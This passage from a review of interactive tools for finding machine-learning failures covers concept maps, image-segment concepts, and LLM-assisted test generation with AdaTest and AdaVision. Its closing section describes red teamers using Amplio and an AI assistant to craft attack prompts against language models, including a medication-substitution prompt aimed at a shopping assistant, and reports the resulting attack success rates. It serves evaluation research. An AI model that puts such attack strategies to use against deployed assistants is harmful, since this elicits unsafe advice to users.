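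One participant developed a routine. He looked for negative predictions around positive anchors, then for groups with mixed predictions near those anchors. He made new anchors from what he found and started again. When they got stuck, one participant went back to the view of the whole dataset, and another removed his anchors to start with a fresh layout.

Many anchors stood for subjects, such as desserts, Turkish cuisine or biography. Others stood for a suspected difficulty. One participant tried to separate recipes that lacked the usual headings, such as ingredients and preparation time, from recipes that had them. Another made separate anchors for false positives, false negatives, true positives and true negatives. These anchors group pages by what the classifier did, so the pages under one anchor may have no subject in common.

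In the clearest case of someone moving from a single error to a failure group, a participant noticed that the classifier had rejected a page listing many recipes and suspected that it would reject others like it. He made an anchor from the page, looked at the pages that gathered around it, and concluded that "basically pages that index a lot of recipes" were misclassified. He had found no pattern of errors among the positive predictions, so he decided that the classifier's main problem was missing cooking pages, specifically lists of recipes and long instructional pages. He was one of the three participants whose pages beat random sampling.

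The tool is meant to support this kind of search, but he based his conclusion on some of the pages around an anchor. To confirm a failure group, he would have needed the error rate on recipe lists in general, including those far from the anchor.

Participants' explanations of the errors were even less certain, because the tool offered no way to check them. One thought cooking blogs were hard because they share many words with other blogs. Another blamed words with two meanings, such as "squash", which is both a vegetable and a sport. A third thought some pages had too few words, while the participant who found the recipe lists blamed long pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that an anchor based on page length could test the idea about short pages.

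The study reports the number of errors, not how many participants arrived at concepts such as seasoning or appliances. The researchers knew which features they had deleted, so they could have counted those participants, which would have directly tested whether the map leads people to the missing concept.

Some participants also judged pages by their pictures and layout, although the classifier received only text. Suh and colleagues noticed this even though the tutorial had explained the limitation, and they switched to plain text for their second study. A photograph of a finished dish can help a person label a page correctly, but it does not suggest a word that the classifier could use.

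### Changing ideas of what counts as cooking

Participants sometimes had to decide what the classifier should do before they could tell whether it was wrong. One wasn't sure whether a page about a cookbook counted as cooking, so he chose to "treat it as positive for now". Several participants put ambiguous pages in an anchor, collected similar ones, and decided on the whole set later.

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for this process, in which a person's idea of a class changes as they label. It can lead even experts to label inconsistently. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes nine machine-learning experts who labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so each expert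 changed the labels on about 37 pages. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine.

As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues propose letting people sort items into named groups within each class. Someone labeling pictures of cats could put the lions in a separate group and move the whole group if they later decide that lions don't count as cats. Amershi reports that people with this option revised their labels more often and ended up with more consistent labels. An anchor full of cookbook pages that someone hasn't decided how to label works in much the same way.

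The anchors also changed meaning. One participant started an anchor called "cucumber" and later renamed it "vegetables". Two others removed pages from an anchor because it had drifted from what they first intended. Such changes are a normal part of exploring unfamiliar data, but they make it harder to say which concept a person tested, since a page that looked out of place near "cucumber" may be ordinary near "vegetables".

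Unsettled definitions also affect what counts as a failure group. Whether a classifier is wrong to reject every cookbook page depends on whether cookbooks belong to the class. Chen and colleagues used the directory's categories as the true labels, so participants' doubts did not change the error counts. Outside a study, there may be no such labels, and the person then has to define the class before measuring the error rate.

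### Limits of the design

The recordings are good evidence of how people search with a concept map. They show people using anchors to test suspicions and postpone difficult decisions, which could not be learned from error counts alone. It is much harder to tell how many of the errors people would have missed without the map.

The artificial gaps made the task easier because 886 of the 3,691 pages, almost one in four, were feature blindness errors, the kind participants were looking for. A carefully developed classifier might have far fewer. The map was also well suited to bringing out the missing concepts, since the deleted features were word lists and the map compared pages by their words. It might do less well with a concept that depends on tone or the order of events.

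The effect of the balanced dataset is less clear. Half the pages were about cooking, so both the map and random sampling could supply plenty of positive pages. When the important class is rare, random sampling finds few of its members. An anchor could still gather them if the user has an example to start from, but it might also attract many unrelated pages.

The biggest gap is that no comparison group used a different tool. The samplers are a poor substitute because they select pages without anyone reading them. People given a simple keyword search, the same instructions and the same 20 minutes might have found just as many errors. Chen and colleagues argued that no existing tool for exploring data with user-defined concepts was similar enough to be a baseline. In the second study, however, Suh and colleagues gave people uncertainty sampling and keyword search as the alternative to the map.

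## Controlled comparisons of concept tools with simpler ones

Unlike their first study of AnchorViz, Chen and colleagues' second study, published in 2019, compared the map with another tool and let participants write features. Each of the 14 participants built two text classifiers from scratch, one with the map and one with uncertainty sampling plus keyword search. All worked at a large software company. Three had only taken machine learning courses, and the other 11 built models or had a doctorate in a related field.

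### Building a classifier with and without the map

The data came from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of messages posted to 20 online discussion groups in 1993. One classifier had to recognize messages about cars, and the other had to recognize messages about gun politics. Each topic made up about 5% of the 11,314 messages available for labeling.

Every classifier started with ten labeled messages and one feature, message length, and performed at best slightly better than chance. Participants then had 20 minutes to add labels and word-list features, and the software retrained the classifier after each change. The software also flagged wrong labels for participants to correct, so careless labeling could not explain the results.

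The two interfaces differed in how people chose what to read. One showed a single message at a time, picked by uncertainty sampling, or the results of a keyword search. The other showed only the 100 most uncertain messages, on the map with word-list anchors. Both directed people to uncertain messages, so the study mainly tests whether arranging these by concept is better than showing them one at a time.

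| Topic | Tool | Labels | Features | Test accuracy | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Uncertainty sampling and search | 36.3 | 8.0 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Cars | Map | 25.3 | 9.3 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Gun politics | Uncertainty sampling and search | 48.3 | 6.9 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Gun politics | Map | 27.0 | 7.1 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The last column measures how well the classifier ranks positive messages above negative ones, where 1 is perfect. The accuracies are probably for a test set with equal numbers of both classes, because a classifier that labeled every message negative would be right about 95% of the time on the full test set.

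Map users reached about the same accuracy with fewer labels, which Chen and colleagues count as an advantage because labeling is expensive. But the map saved no time, since both groups worked for 20 minutes. Map users spent some of that time arranging anchors instead of labeling.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the interfaces were statistically significant, because the sample was small and the interfaces did different things. The standard deviations they report allow a rough check. Each person built only one classifier per topic, so each row of the table averages seven people, and the two rows for a topic come from different people. On average, map users gave 11 fewer labels for cars, with a standard error of about 6, and 21 fewer for gun politics, with a standard error of about 12. Neither difference is convincing alone, but together they make it likely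 that map users label less.

The accuracy result is much less certain. For cars, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so the study might have found a tie even if either tool were eight points better.

### Better labels or better features

To compare the labels alone, Chen and colleagues trained new classifiers on each participant's labels, using ordinary word counts as features. Classifiers trained on labels from uncertainty sampling did slightly better, by 4.4% for cars and 3.6% for gun politics. But uncertainty sampling also produced more labels, by 44% and 79% respectively, so each label from the map may have helped the classifier more on average. Checking this would require comparing equal numbers of labels from the two methods.

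To compare the features alone, the researchers trained classifiers with each participant's features on a large, balanced set of labeled messages. For gun politics, the features written with the map gave 6.7% higher accuracy and 18.0% higher recall (the share of gun messages the classifier finds), with similar precision. These word lists apparently covered more of the ways people write about guns. For cars, the main difference was that map users' features reached high accuracy earlier in the session.

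This is the most encouraging result for the map, because only a new feature can fix feature blindness. However, the evidence comes mainly from one topic and two groups of seven people.

The recordings suggest that the map might help people find messages that prompt new concepts. Only one participant thought of a new concept without a message to prompt it ("DMV", the American office that registers cars). Everyone else got their ideas from messages they read. For example, one participant saw "founding fathers" in a message and then thought of "second amendment". Map users could see which messages their existing anchors attracted and look among the rest for something new. Keyword search required people to have a word in mind already, and one participant said she didn't know what to search for.

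People could also check a concept faster with the map, because they could see at a glance whether the predictions near its anchor fit. With keyword search, they had to open the matching messages one by one. Thirteen of the 14 participants moved anchors to see which predictions moved with them.

### Which tool participants preferred

Eight participants preferred the map, two preferred uncertainty sampling with search, and four had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either tool, the ten who chose would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. In the survey, the tools' average ratings differed by at most 0.4 on a five-point scale, and no difference was significant. The largest difference was in how easy participants found it to identify good features. It favoured uncertainty sampling, even though map users wrote better features for gun politics.

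Participants could also misjudge how much they had achieved. The one who built the most accurate car classifier (88.5%) used the map and added only 13 labels to the initial ten, but she complained about how few messages she had labeled.

Participants also complained that the middle of the map was cluttered and that they didn't know where to begin or what to do next. One got stuck when all the predictions seemed right and wanted to switch to uncertainty sampling for a quick burst of labeling. Two others wanted a combination of the tools. This seems sensible, since uncertainty sampling keeps supplying new messages and the map helps people see what their features do.

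### Building concepts from pieces of images

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for building concepts from image segments, which can be used on photographs without captions, where word lists do not work. The user first looks at a table of which classes the classifier confuses, then selects a group of similar images on a map. The tool sorts these images into four panels by their true and predicted class. If many of the cats misclassified as dogs are on grass, the user can build a concept for grass. The user has the tool cut the images into segments, then clicks on a patch of grass. The tool adds the most similar segments, and the user removes any that don't belong and names the concept.

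Each image and segment has an embedding, a vector taken from an inner layer of the classifier. The concept's vector, $v_c$, is the average of its segments' vectors. The concept's basic association with an image $x$ is the cosine similarity between $v_c$ and the image's vector, $v_x$. For example, if the image's vector is (3, 4) and a grass concept's vector is (2, 0), the association is 6/(5 × 2), or 0.6.

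In practice, segments lie far from whole images in the embedding space, so different concepts get nearly the same similarity. ESCAPE first puts both on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation of the image vectors. It also checks whether grass stands out from the other concepts in an image, and combines the two results:

$$CA_{comb}=\left(\frac{w}{E}+\frac{1-w}{R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here, $R$ is the image's percentile rank for similarity to grass and $E$ is its rank for how much grass stands out. Ahn and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.2, so similarity counts more. An image with $R$ = 0.9 and $E$ = 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with the values swapped scores 0.55.

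The tool checks whether the training data link grass to dogs by computing a disparity, which is the sum of the grass scores of all dog images minus the sum for all cat images. If two dog images score 0.8 and 0.7 and two cat images score 0.3 and 0.2, the disparity is 1.0, so grass is biased towards dogs. Because the formula uses sums, it is only reliable when the classes are about the same size. Three dog images and one cat image that all score 0.5 would also give a disparity of 1.0, although the average score is the same for both classes.

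A disparity in the training data does not prove that grass causes errors. For this, ESCAPE uses a second measure, which it applies to the misclassified images. It estimates how the score for the wrong class would change if the image's vector moved slightly towards the concept:

$$S(x,c)=\nabla f_{\text{dog}}(v_x)\cdot v_c$$

The gradient $\nabla f_{\text{dog}}$ gives the change in the dog score for a small increase in each number of the vector. Suppose the gradient is (0.05, −0.02) for a cat misclassified as a dog. Its dot product with the grass vector (2, 0) is 0.10, which is positive, so making the image more grass-like would raise the dog score and reinforce the error. ESCAPE plots each concept by both measures, so users can look for concepts that are biased towards one class and also push images of the other class into it.

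### Weakening a harmful association

Once users have found such a concept, they can remove it from the training images most associated with it. ESCAPE does this by subtracting the part of each image's vector that points in the concept's direction:

$$v_i' = v_i-\frac{v_i\cdot v_c}{v_c\cdot v_c}\,v_c$$

If grass is at (2, 0), removing it moves a dog image from (3, 4) to (0, 4), and the image's similarity to grass falls from 0.6 to 0. The result depends on how cleanly the user defines the concept. Suppose the second number represents ear shape, and some of the grass segments include part of a dog's ear, which puts the concept at (2, 1). Removing the concept then moves the same image to (−1, 2), so its value for ear shape falls from 4 to 2.

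The user chooses how many images to change, with the help of a chart that shows how much of the disparity would remain. If it falls from 10 to 6, the remaining share is 0.6. (The formula in the paper has a sign reversed and would give 1.4.)

Ahn and colleagues tested this step on image classifiers based on ResNet50, a neural network from 2016. They used photographs of cats and dogs and of celebrity faces, as well as Pascal VOC, a general image collection. In one version of the cats and dogs data, they strengthened some associations by removing training images, such as those of cats on grass.

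| Classifier | Accuracy before | After removing a concept | After changing random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, strengthened associations | 91.8% | 93.2% (grass), 92.2% (person) | 91.5% |
| Cats and dogs, original | 88.0% | 88.7% (grass), 88.7% (cage) | 87.8% |
| Female and male faces | 90.6% | 91.0% (smiling), 91.1% (eyeglasses) | 90.0% |
| Trains and aeroplanes | 81.3% | 82.0% (straight lines) | 81.1% |

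Accuracy rose in all seven cases and fell in all four random comparisons, but most of the changes are small. The original cats and dogs dataset has 2,600 images, so a gain of 0.7 percentage points is at most 18 images. The table also gives only overall accuracy, while someone who removes grass mainly wants to know whether the classifier now recognises cats on grass. The gain on those images could be much larger than the overall gain.

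In a separate test on misclassified images, Ahn and colleagues counted how many of the top five and top ten results for a concept showed it. Overall, the combined score did better than cosine similarity alone.

### Finding planted associations

For the user experiment, Ahn and colleagues recruited 22 students of computing, information science or statistics, 13 of them at doctoral level. Eleven used ESCAPE, and the other 11 used a simpler tool with a table of confused classes and a list of images with each image's true class, predicted class and confidence. Both groups examined the cats and dogs classifier with strengthened associations and tried to work out which concepts it had linked to which class.

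| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cage and cat | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass and dog | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person and dog | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object and cat | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue and dog | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

ESCAPE users found 22 of a possible 55 associations (40%), while the other group found 8 (15%). If the tools were equally good, a difference as large as the one for cages or grass would occur only two or three times in a hundred. This is better evidence than the first AnchorViz study's, because the researchers counted how many people found each planted association.

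Almost nobody found the last two associations. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these were less noticeable in the test images because they were the least biased towards one class. The experiment therefore supports using ESCAPE to find strong associations, but provides little evidence about subtle ones.

The comparison also doesn't show that building concepts helped. ESCAPE users had a map of the images, a confidence filter and panels for comparing correct and incorrect predictions, and the other group had none of these. Participants used the map and the panels most often to come up with hypotheses. Someone could notice that many misclassified cats are on grass without building a grass concept. A fairer baseline would include everything in ESCAPE except the concept tools. Ahn and colleagues call their baseline a workaround, because they could not run the tools from related studies.

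ESCAPE users rated their tool 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.8 for the simpler tool. They also rated it as more interactive. The paper reports a p-value of 0.039 for this difference, but its averages and standard deviations give about 0.08. The simpler tool scored slightly higher for ease of use.

### What such small groups can reveal

With 11 people per tool, only large effects can be distinguished from chance. If two of 11 people find a concept with the simpler tool, at least eight of 11 must find it with the other tool for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided exact test. Doubling the number of successes from two to four would be valuable in practice, but an experiment of this size would probably miss the improvement. Small studies can therefore show that a tool is much better for a particular task, as ESCAPE was for finding cages and grass.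 The accuracy result for AnchorViz is easy to misread as showing that two tools are equally good, which a small study cannot establish.

The participants already understood classifiers, and the tasks involved subjects that most adults know, such as cars and pets. A doctor checking a classifier for medical scans would know far more about the images but perhaps less about thresholds and embeddings. Neither study shows whether such a person would do better or worse with a concept tool. The sessions were also short, which put complex tools at a disadvantage because people had little time to learn them.

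*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes an experiment in which 37 people who could not program made personal filters for social media content. They did this by labeling examples, writing rules or describing what they wanted to a large language model. The language model produced the best filters, but people preferred different ways of starting in different situations and had trouble refining their filters with all three methods. Some combined the methods by putting examples or rule-like instructions into their prompts. The results suggest that a tool based on examples or word lists should now also be compared with one that accepts a plain description, although the experiment tested building classifiers and does not show which method is best for finding errors.

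### When a language model suggests the concepts

In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that uses a language model to suggest concepts. Users examine pictures from an image generator by defining criteria, such as the gender of the doctor in each picture. A language model labels every picture by that criterion, and the tool shows the results in a bar chart. The tool can also suggest new criteria and new prompts for the image generator. A diagram called a scene graph organises the objects in the pictures and their properties.

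Twenty students and four expert auditors used the tool to look for problems in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. Everyone began with a version that had neither the scene graph nor the suggestions. Half then used a version with only the scene graph, and half used one with only the suggestions. Both groups finished with the full tool. They had 15 minutes with each version.

People used more criteria in all the enhanced versions, and the most in the full tool. But they bookmarked fewer charts and pictures. Huang and colleagues used bookmarks as a rough count of findings, and bookmarks per prompt fell from 1.2 in the basic version to 0.8 in the full one. The language model wrote 78% of the criteria in the full tool, so the larger number of criteria doesn't mean that people thought of more concepts themselves.

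The fixed order makes these changes hard to interpret. Participants could reuse their prompts, and some said it was harder to find anything new in later sessions. Huang and colleagues chose this order because they worried that people who had seen the full tool would judge the basic one by what it lacked. The two middle versions can be compared more fairly because each group used its version second. The suggestions led people to try more prompts and generate more pictures, while the scene graph alone did not noticeably change either number.

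Participants rated their own performance higher with the full tool than with the basic one, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the researchers had no list of known faults in the image generator, so they could not check whether the full tool helped participants find more of them.

Many participants noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half tried to correct the labels or have the model redo them, and many ended up trusting wrong results. For instance, if the model mislabels the doctors' gender, the bar chart may show a bias that isn't in the pictures or hide one that is.

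## Searching beyond the dataset by describing a group in words

A concept map shows only items already in the dataset. If the food blogger's dataset contains no catering pages, he can't use any anchor to discover that his classifier fails on them. With other tools, the user describes the concept in words. The software then fetches matching items from a much larger pool, or a language model writes new ones, and the user checks how the tested model handles them.

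### Writing test sentences with a language model

Ribeiro and Lundberg did this for text with the tool AdaTest, described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). A test in AdaTest is an input plus an expectation about the output, for example that a sentiment classifier should not call "I am a racial minority" negative. Users sort tests into folders called topics, one for each concept.

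The user starts with a few tests on a topic, and the tested model may pass all of them. AdaTest puts seven of these tests into a prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to generate more like them. Tests that the tested model fails or nearly fails tend to go at the end of the prompt, where they influence GPT-3 most. GPT-3 typically writes 25 to 150 new tests. AdaTest runs the tested model on all of them and shows the user the most likely failures. The user accepts the valid ones, which feed into the next prompt, so each round moves closer to sentences that fit the topic and that the tested model gets wrong.

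One participant looked for negative sentences that a classifier would label positive. The classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0 for "This is not good". It rose to 0.28 for a suggested sentence about pizza, 0.6 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The participant did not have to predict that the classifier would mislabel the last sentence.

A person still has to read the suggestions, because an unexpected prediction may be correct. GPT-3 also proposed that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. Most readers would call that sentence negative, so the test is invalid.

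Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to test a commercial sentiment classifier and the text generator GPT-2. The participants used AdaTest and, for comparison, CheckList, in which people write sentence templates. The CheckList interface matched AdaTest's and showed live model scores. Participants had eight minutes per task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and by a single test.

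Another 24 people, none with a technical background, tested a model that scores online comments for toxicity. They looked for political opinions that they considered fit to post but the model rated as toxic. They wrote sentences by hand for five minutes, with live scores, and then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Practice may explain part of the gain, since writing by hand always came first. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold gain.

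These participants tested opinions from both the left and the right, so each had to represent the other side on one topic. Raters who held those views accepted the resulting sentences half as often as sentences by people who shared the raters' politics. A language model can supply many sentences, but the user must know the group well enough to choose the realistic ones.

### Testing again after a repair

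AdaTest users can fine-tune the model on the failed tests, which means training it a little further on them, and then search again, because the first repair often overcorrects. After fine-tuning on neutral sentences about immigration, one sentiment model often classified strongly worded ones as neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of testing revealed this, and more fine-tuning fixed it.

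In a repair experiment, Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to recognise duplicate questions. On a difficult outside test set, its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% with data from AdaTest but fell to 32.9% with data from CheckList templates. Both repairs lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by a little under one percentage point.

The user usually stops when failures become hard to find, but others may remain. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes CoDev, a tool that also uses GPT-3 but steers it towards sentences on which a separate model of the concept disagrees with the main model. Ribeiro and Lundberg had already debugged a question classifier until failures were hard to find, and CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of failure within each concept.

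Users may also be unsure what the right answer is. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, which adds a "Not sure" label for such cases. Participants in the first AnchorViz study similarly put cookbook pages in an anchor and postponed the decision. AdaTest++ also shows the topics as a folder tree and suggests new topics separately from new tests.

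### Fetching images that match a phrase

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, adapted the approach to images. Their tool, AdaVision, searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text, using CLIP's shared embedding space for words and pictures. It works in a loop:

1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign". CLIP turns it into a vector, and the tool fetches the images with the closest vectors.
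2. The tool runs the tested model on these images, and the user labels some of the results as pass, fail or off-topic. Off-topic images don't fit the description or would not occur in the model's intended use.
3. The tool forms a new query between the description and the earlier failures and fetches more images. It drops any image whose cosine similarity to an already labeled one is above 0.9.
4. Small classifiers sort the new images, with likely failures first and likely off-topic images last. The user labels some of these, changes the description if necessary, and continues.

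The 0.9 limit guards against the near-copies that Bansal and Weld saw in the bandit search. It doesn't guarantee variety, since a hundred different photographs of snowy stop signs could all satisfy it.

For the new query, the tool draws up to three labeled images at random, with chances proportional to

$$a_j = 1 - y_j\,s_j$$

Here, $y_j$ is 1 if the model passed on image $j$ and −1 if it failed, and $s_j$ is the model's confidence. Suppose the user has labelled a failure at 0.9 confidence, a failure at 0.5 and a pass at 0.8. Their values are 1.9, 1.5 and 0.2, so the first draw picks them with probabilities of about 53%, 42% and 6%. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule favours confident errors.

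The tool averages the vectors of the drawn images with random weights. It then combines the result, $q_i$, with the description's vector, $q_t$:

$$q = w_i\,q_i + w_t\,q_t, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}$$

The angle between the two vectors is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query is the failures' vector when $\lambda = 0$ and the description's vector when $\lambda = 1$. In between, it lies on the arc joining them, so if both vectors have length 1, the query does too.

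Suppose the failure vector $q_i$ is (1, 0) and the description vector $q_t$ is (0.5, 0.87), which puts them 60 degrees apart. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, both weights are sin 30° / sin 60°, or 0.58, and the query is (0.87, 0.5), 30 degrees from each vector. With $\lambda$ = 0.25, the weights are 0.82 and 0.30, and the query is (0.97, 0.26), 15 degrees from $q_i$ and 45 degrees from $q_t$.

An image with the same vector as the failures has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to the description, so a plain text search might rank it far down the list. Its similarity to the halfway query is 0.87. The exact shape of the path hardly matters, because cosine similarity ignores length and an ordinary average that gives the failures three quarters of the weight would point 14 degrees from them instead of 15. Since $\lambda$ is random, some queries are close to the description and others are very close to the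 failures.

The sorting classifiers learn from the user's labels within the current topic. The pass/fail classifier takes the CLIP vectors of both the image and the model's output, because the same picture of a banana can pass with one prediction and fail with another. Training takes less than a second, so the tool retrains the classifiers after every round. Users can skip images marked as likely passes, which saves labeling but could cause them to miss a failure unlike the ones they have already labeled.

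### Suggesting groups to explore

Recognising a failure is much easier than thinking of something that might cause one, such as snow on a stop sign. AdaVision therefore uses prepared questions to get ideas from GPT-3. Some of these questions are about unexpected places to see a stop sign, conditions that would make it hard to see, or things of the same shape.

The tool then puts GPT-3's answers into a second prompt, together with topics the user has already explored. It places the topics with the highest failure rates last, because GPT-3 gives more weight to the end of a prompt. The tool shows the second set of answers as a list for the user to pick from. Users can skip a poor suggestion in a moment, so the list can contain many. Of the 34 people who used the suggestions in the study described below, 24 found them helpful.

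This means the user doesn't have to rely on memory alone. However, GPT-3 has no access to the tested model or the images. Until the user has found some failures, its suggestions reflect conditions that might make a stop sign hard to recognise in general, and the tested model may handle all of them well.

### How much the adaptive search adds

Gao and colleagues first tested the queries without users. They chose 12 broad descriptions, six for an image classifier (such as "a photo of a banana") and six for a model that locates objects on the road. For each description, they fetched 100 images using the text alone and 100 using adaptive queries, and one of the researchers labeled them all. The adaptive queries found significantly more failures on average. The advantage appeared once the search had found its first few failures and could use them to guide later queries.

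This experiment measures how many failures are found but not how many kinds. Adaptive queries look for images that resemble earlier failures, so some of the extra failures they find probably belong to the same group. These help confirm the group and provide training images for repairing the model, but they are less useful for finding out what else the model gets wrong.

In the user study, 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field each completed two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, in random order. They used all of AdaVision in one round and a version without adaptive queries, topic suggestions or sorting classifiers in the other. They could still search by text and see the model's predictions in the reduced version, so it is a fairer baseline than ESCAPE's, which lacked several features unrelated to concepts.

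| Task | Tested model | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object in pictures of bananas or brooms | ViT-H/14 | 16 | 0.59 |
| Locating bicycles or stop signs | Google Cloud Vision | 16 | 0.88 |
| Describing scenes in kitchens or primary schools | OFA-Huge | 8 | 0.97 |

Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive version, and the difference was statistically significant for all three tasks. Judging from the reported test statistics, the effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of people's individual gains. If the gains followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.59 would mean that about 72% of people do better with the adaptive version, and 0.97 would mean about 83%.

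The researchers also counted "bugs", meaning topics where someone had found eight failures (for locating objects) or ten (for the other tasks). With the adaptive version, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one bug, compared with 16 with the simpler version. Twelve participants found two or more with the adaptive version, and one participant did with the simpler version. If the versions were equally good, a difference this large in the number who found two or more would occur at most three or four times in a thousand.

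Some of the bugs would be hard to guess. ViT-H/14 tended to predict "microwave" for images with a kitchen countertop, and "cauldron" for images with a witch's hat. Google's model missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

This study defines a bug by the number of failures, not the failure rate. Ten failures count whether they come from 30 images or 300, and a tool that searches for failures will reach ten sooner even if the model does well on many images that fit the description.

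The study also switched off adaptive queries, suggestions and sorting all at once, so any of the three could explain why participants rated the search as easier with the full tool (3.05 on a five-point scale of difficulty, compared with 4.10). The experiment on 12 topics shows that adaptive queries help on their own, but no experiment tested the suggestions or the sorting separately.

### Repairing the groups that people found

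Gao and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning ViT-H/14 on the images could fix its errors. They took 30 topics, five for each of six objects, including "banana on kitchen countertop" and "lemon tea with lemon". Participants had found the topics for four of the objects, and one of the researchers had found the rest. They fine-tuned the classifier on 20 images per topic, 600 in all, and tested it on 50 other images from each topic. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 images fetched with generic descriptions, such as "an image of banana".

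| Test images | Before | After generic images | After images from the found topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found topics, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Found topics, images from a Google search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other difficult topics with the same objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet, the standard test set | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The rise from 72.6% to 91.2% overstates the benefit of finding the topics, because generic images alone produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points. The generic images may have made the classifier more likely to predict those six objects, which would help on these topics because every test image contains one of them. The found images added 8.7 points, halving the errors that remained with generic images alone.

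A classifier could also improve on images of lemon tea by wrongly labeling bowls of broth as lemons. To check for this, Gao and colleagues tested 19 topics that look similar but have different correct labels, such as clear soup and a microwave in a kitchen. Accuracy on these did not fall, so the classifier had not improved by making new errors on similar images.

Overall ImageNet accuracy did not change, but as in the AnchorViz labeling test, an overall figure can hide the repair of rare groups. The repair needed no features written by hand, presumably because ViT-H/14 learns its own.

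Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the repair covers few objects and a single round of testing, and that smaller models may lose more of what they had learned. Ordinary fine-tuning of models that locate objects or write captions requires more than a fail label, because someone has to supply the correct box or caption.

LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well but may not suit medical or satellite images, and CLIP probably represents such images poorly. A different image collection or an image generator could replace LAION-5B, but CLIP's weaknesses would remain. CLIP also struggles with complex descriptions, especially when word order changes the meaning. A search for a dog chasing a cat might return cats chasing dogs, and the user would have to mark these as off-topic.

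### Generating prompts to test language models

A language model accepts any text, so testers need prompts that cover very different situations. Some tools help people organise what they have already seen. *Policy Maps* (2024), for instance, lets developers define concepts such as "political content" as regions on a map of a language model's behaviour. Other tools write new prompts under the user's direction.

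Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Empty Spaces*, built Amplio, which draws a set of test prompts as a map and helps users fill the gaps. The user picks a prompt and can change it in three ways: add or remove concepts, blend it with a second prompt, or have a language model rewrite it according to an instruction. For the first method, the tool changes the prompt's embedding, $s$:

$$s' = s + \sum_j w_j\,c_j$$

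Each $c_j$ is the vector of a concept, and the user sets its weight $w_j$ between −1 and 1. A negative weight removes the concept. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each embedding with a few of 10,000 features. A language model names the features. AdaVision can search a pool for images near its new vector, but Amplio has no such pool, so another model turns the vector back into a sentence.

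Eighteen red teamers at Apple, whose job includes trying to provoke harmful outputs from models, used each method for about eight minutes. Fourteen ranked the written instruction as the most useful method, and ten ranked adding and removing concepts as the least useful. Six noticed that adding and removing concepts brought in unrelated ideas. One participant added the concept of surveillance to a prompt about spying and got a sentence about watching people's "phones and knees".

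Plain instructions could also produce repetitive sentences, and six participants ran into the language model's refusals. Four thought the concept method was good for varying the subject. But Amplio does not run the prompts on a model under test, so the study measured participants' opinions of the prompts, not whether the prompts exposed more failures.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) did measure failures. They had 71 people test a shopping assistant based on Gemini 2.5, a language model from 2025, both with and without AI help. The tester describes a shopper and a product and chooses the kinds of failure to look for, such as unsafe advice or invented specifications. A second language model proposes three messages, each with a strategy and a reason. In one example, the shopper's mother cannot afford her medication, and the shopper asks which supplements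 she could take instead to manage her blood sugar.

The tester can send a message, edit it, ask for others or write one from scratch. The language model also reads the assistant's replies and suggests what to ask next. After the conversation, it marks possible failures for the tester to confirm or dismiss, and drafts a report.

With this help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. AdaTest's results are in failures per minute, so they partly reflect how quickly GPT-3 writes, but a success rate per attack does not. The suggested messages probably account for most of the increase, because the marked failures and draft reports appear only after a conversation ends. The marks and reports could still have contributed if they made testers more willing to count a reply as a failure.

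Individual testers also tried a wider range of attacks with the help, but Park and colleagues found that the suggestions could narrow what people tried afterwards. The suggestions come from a list of 12 strategies, and the models that propose messages and mark failures belong to the same family as the shopping assistant. Park and colleagues warn that fully automated testers may share the blind spots of the models they test. A person who mostly accepts suggestions would run the same risk.

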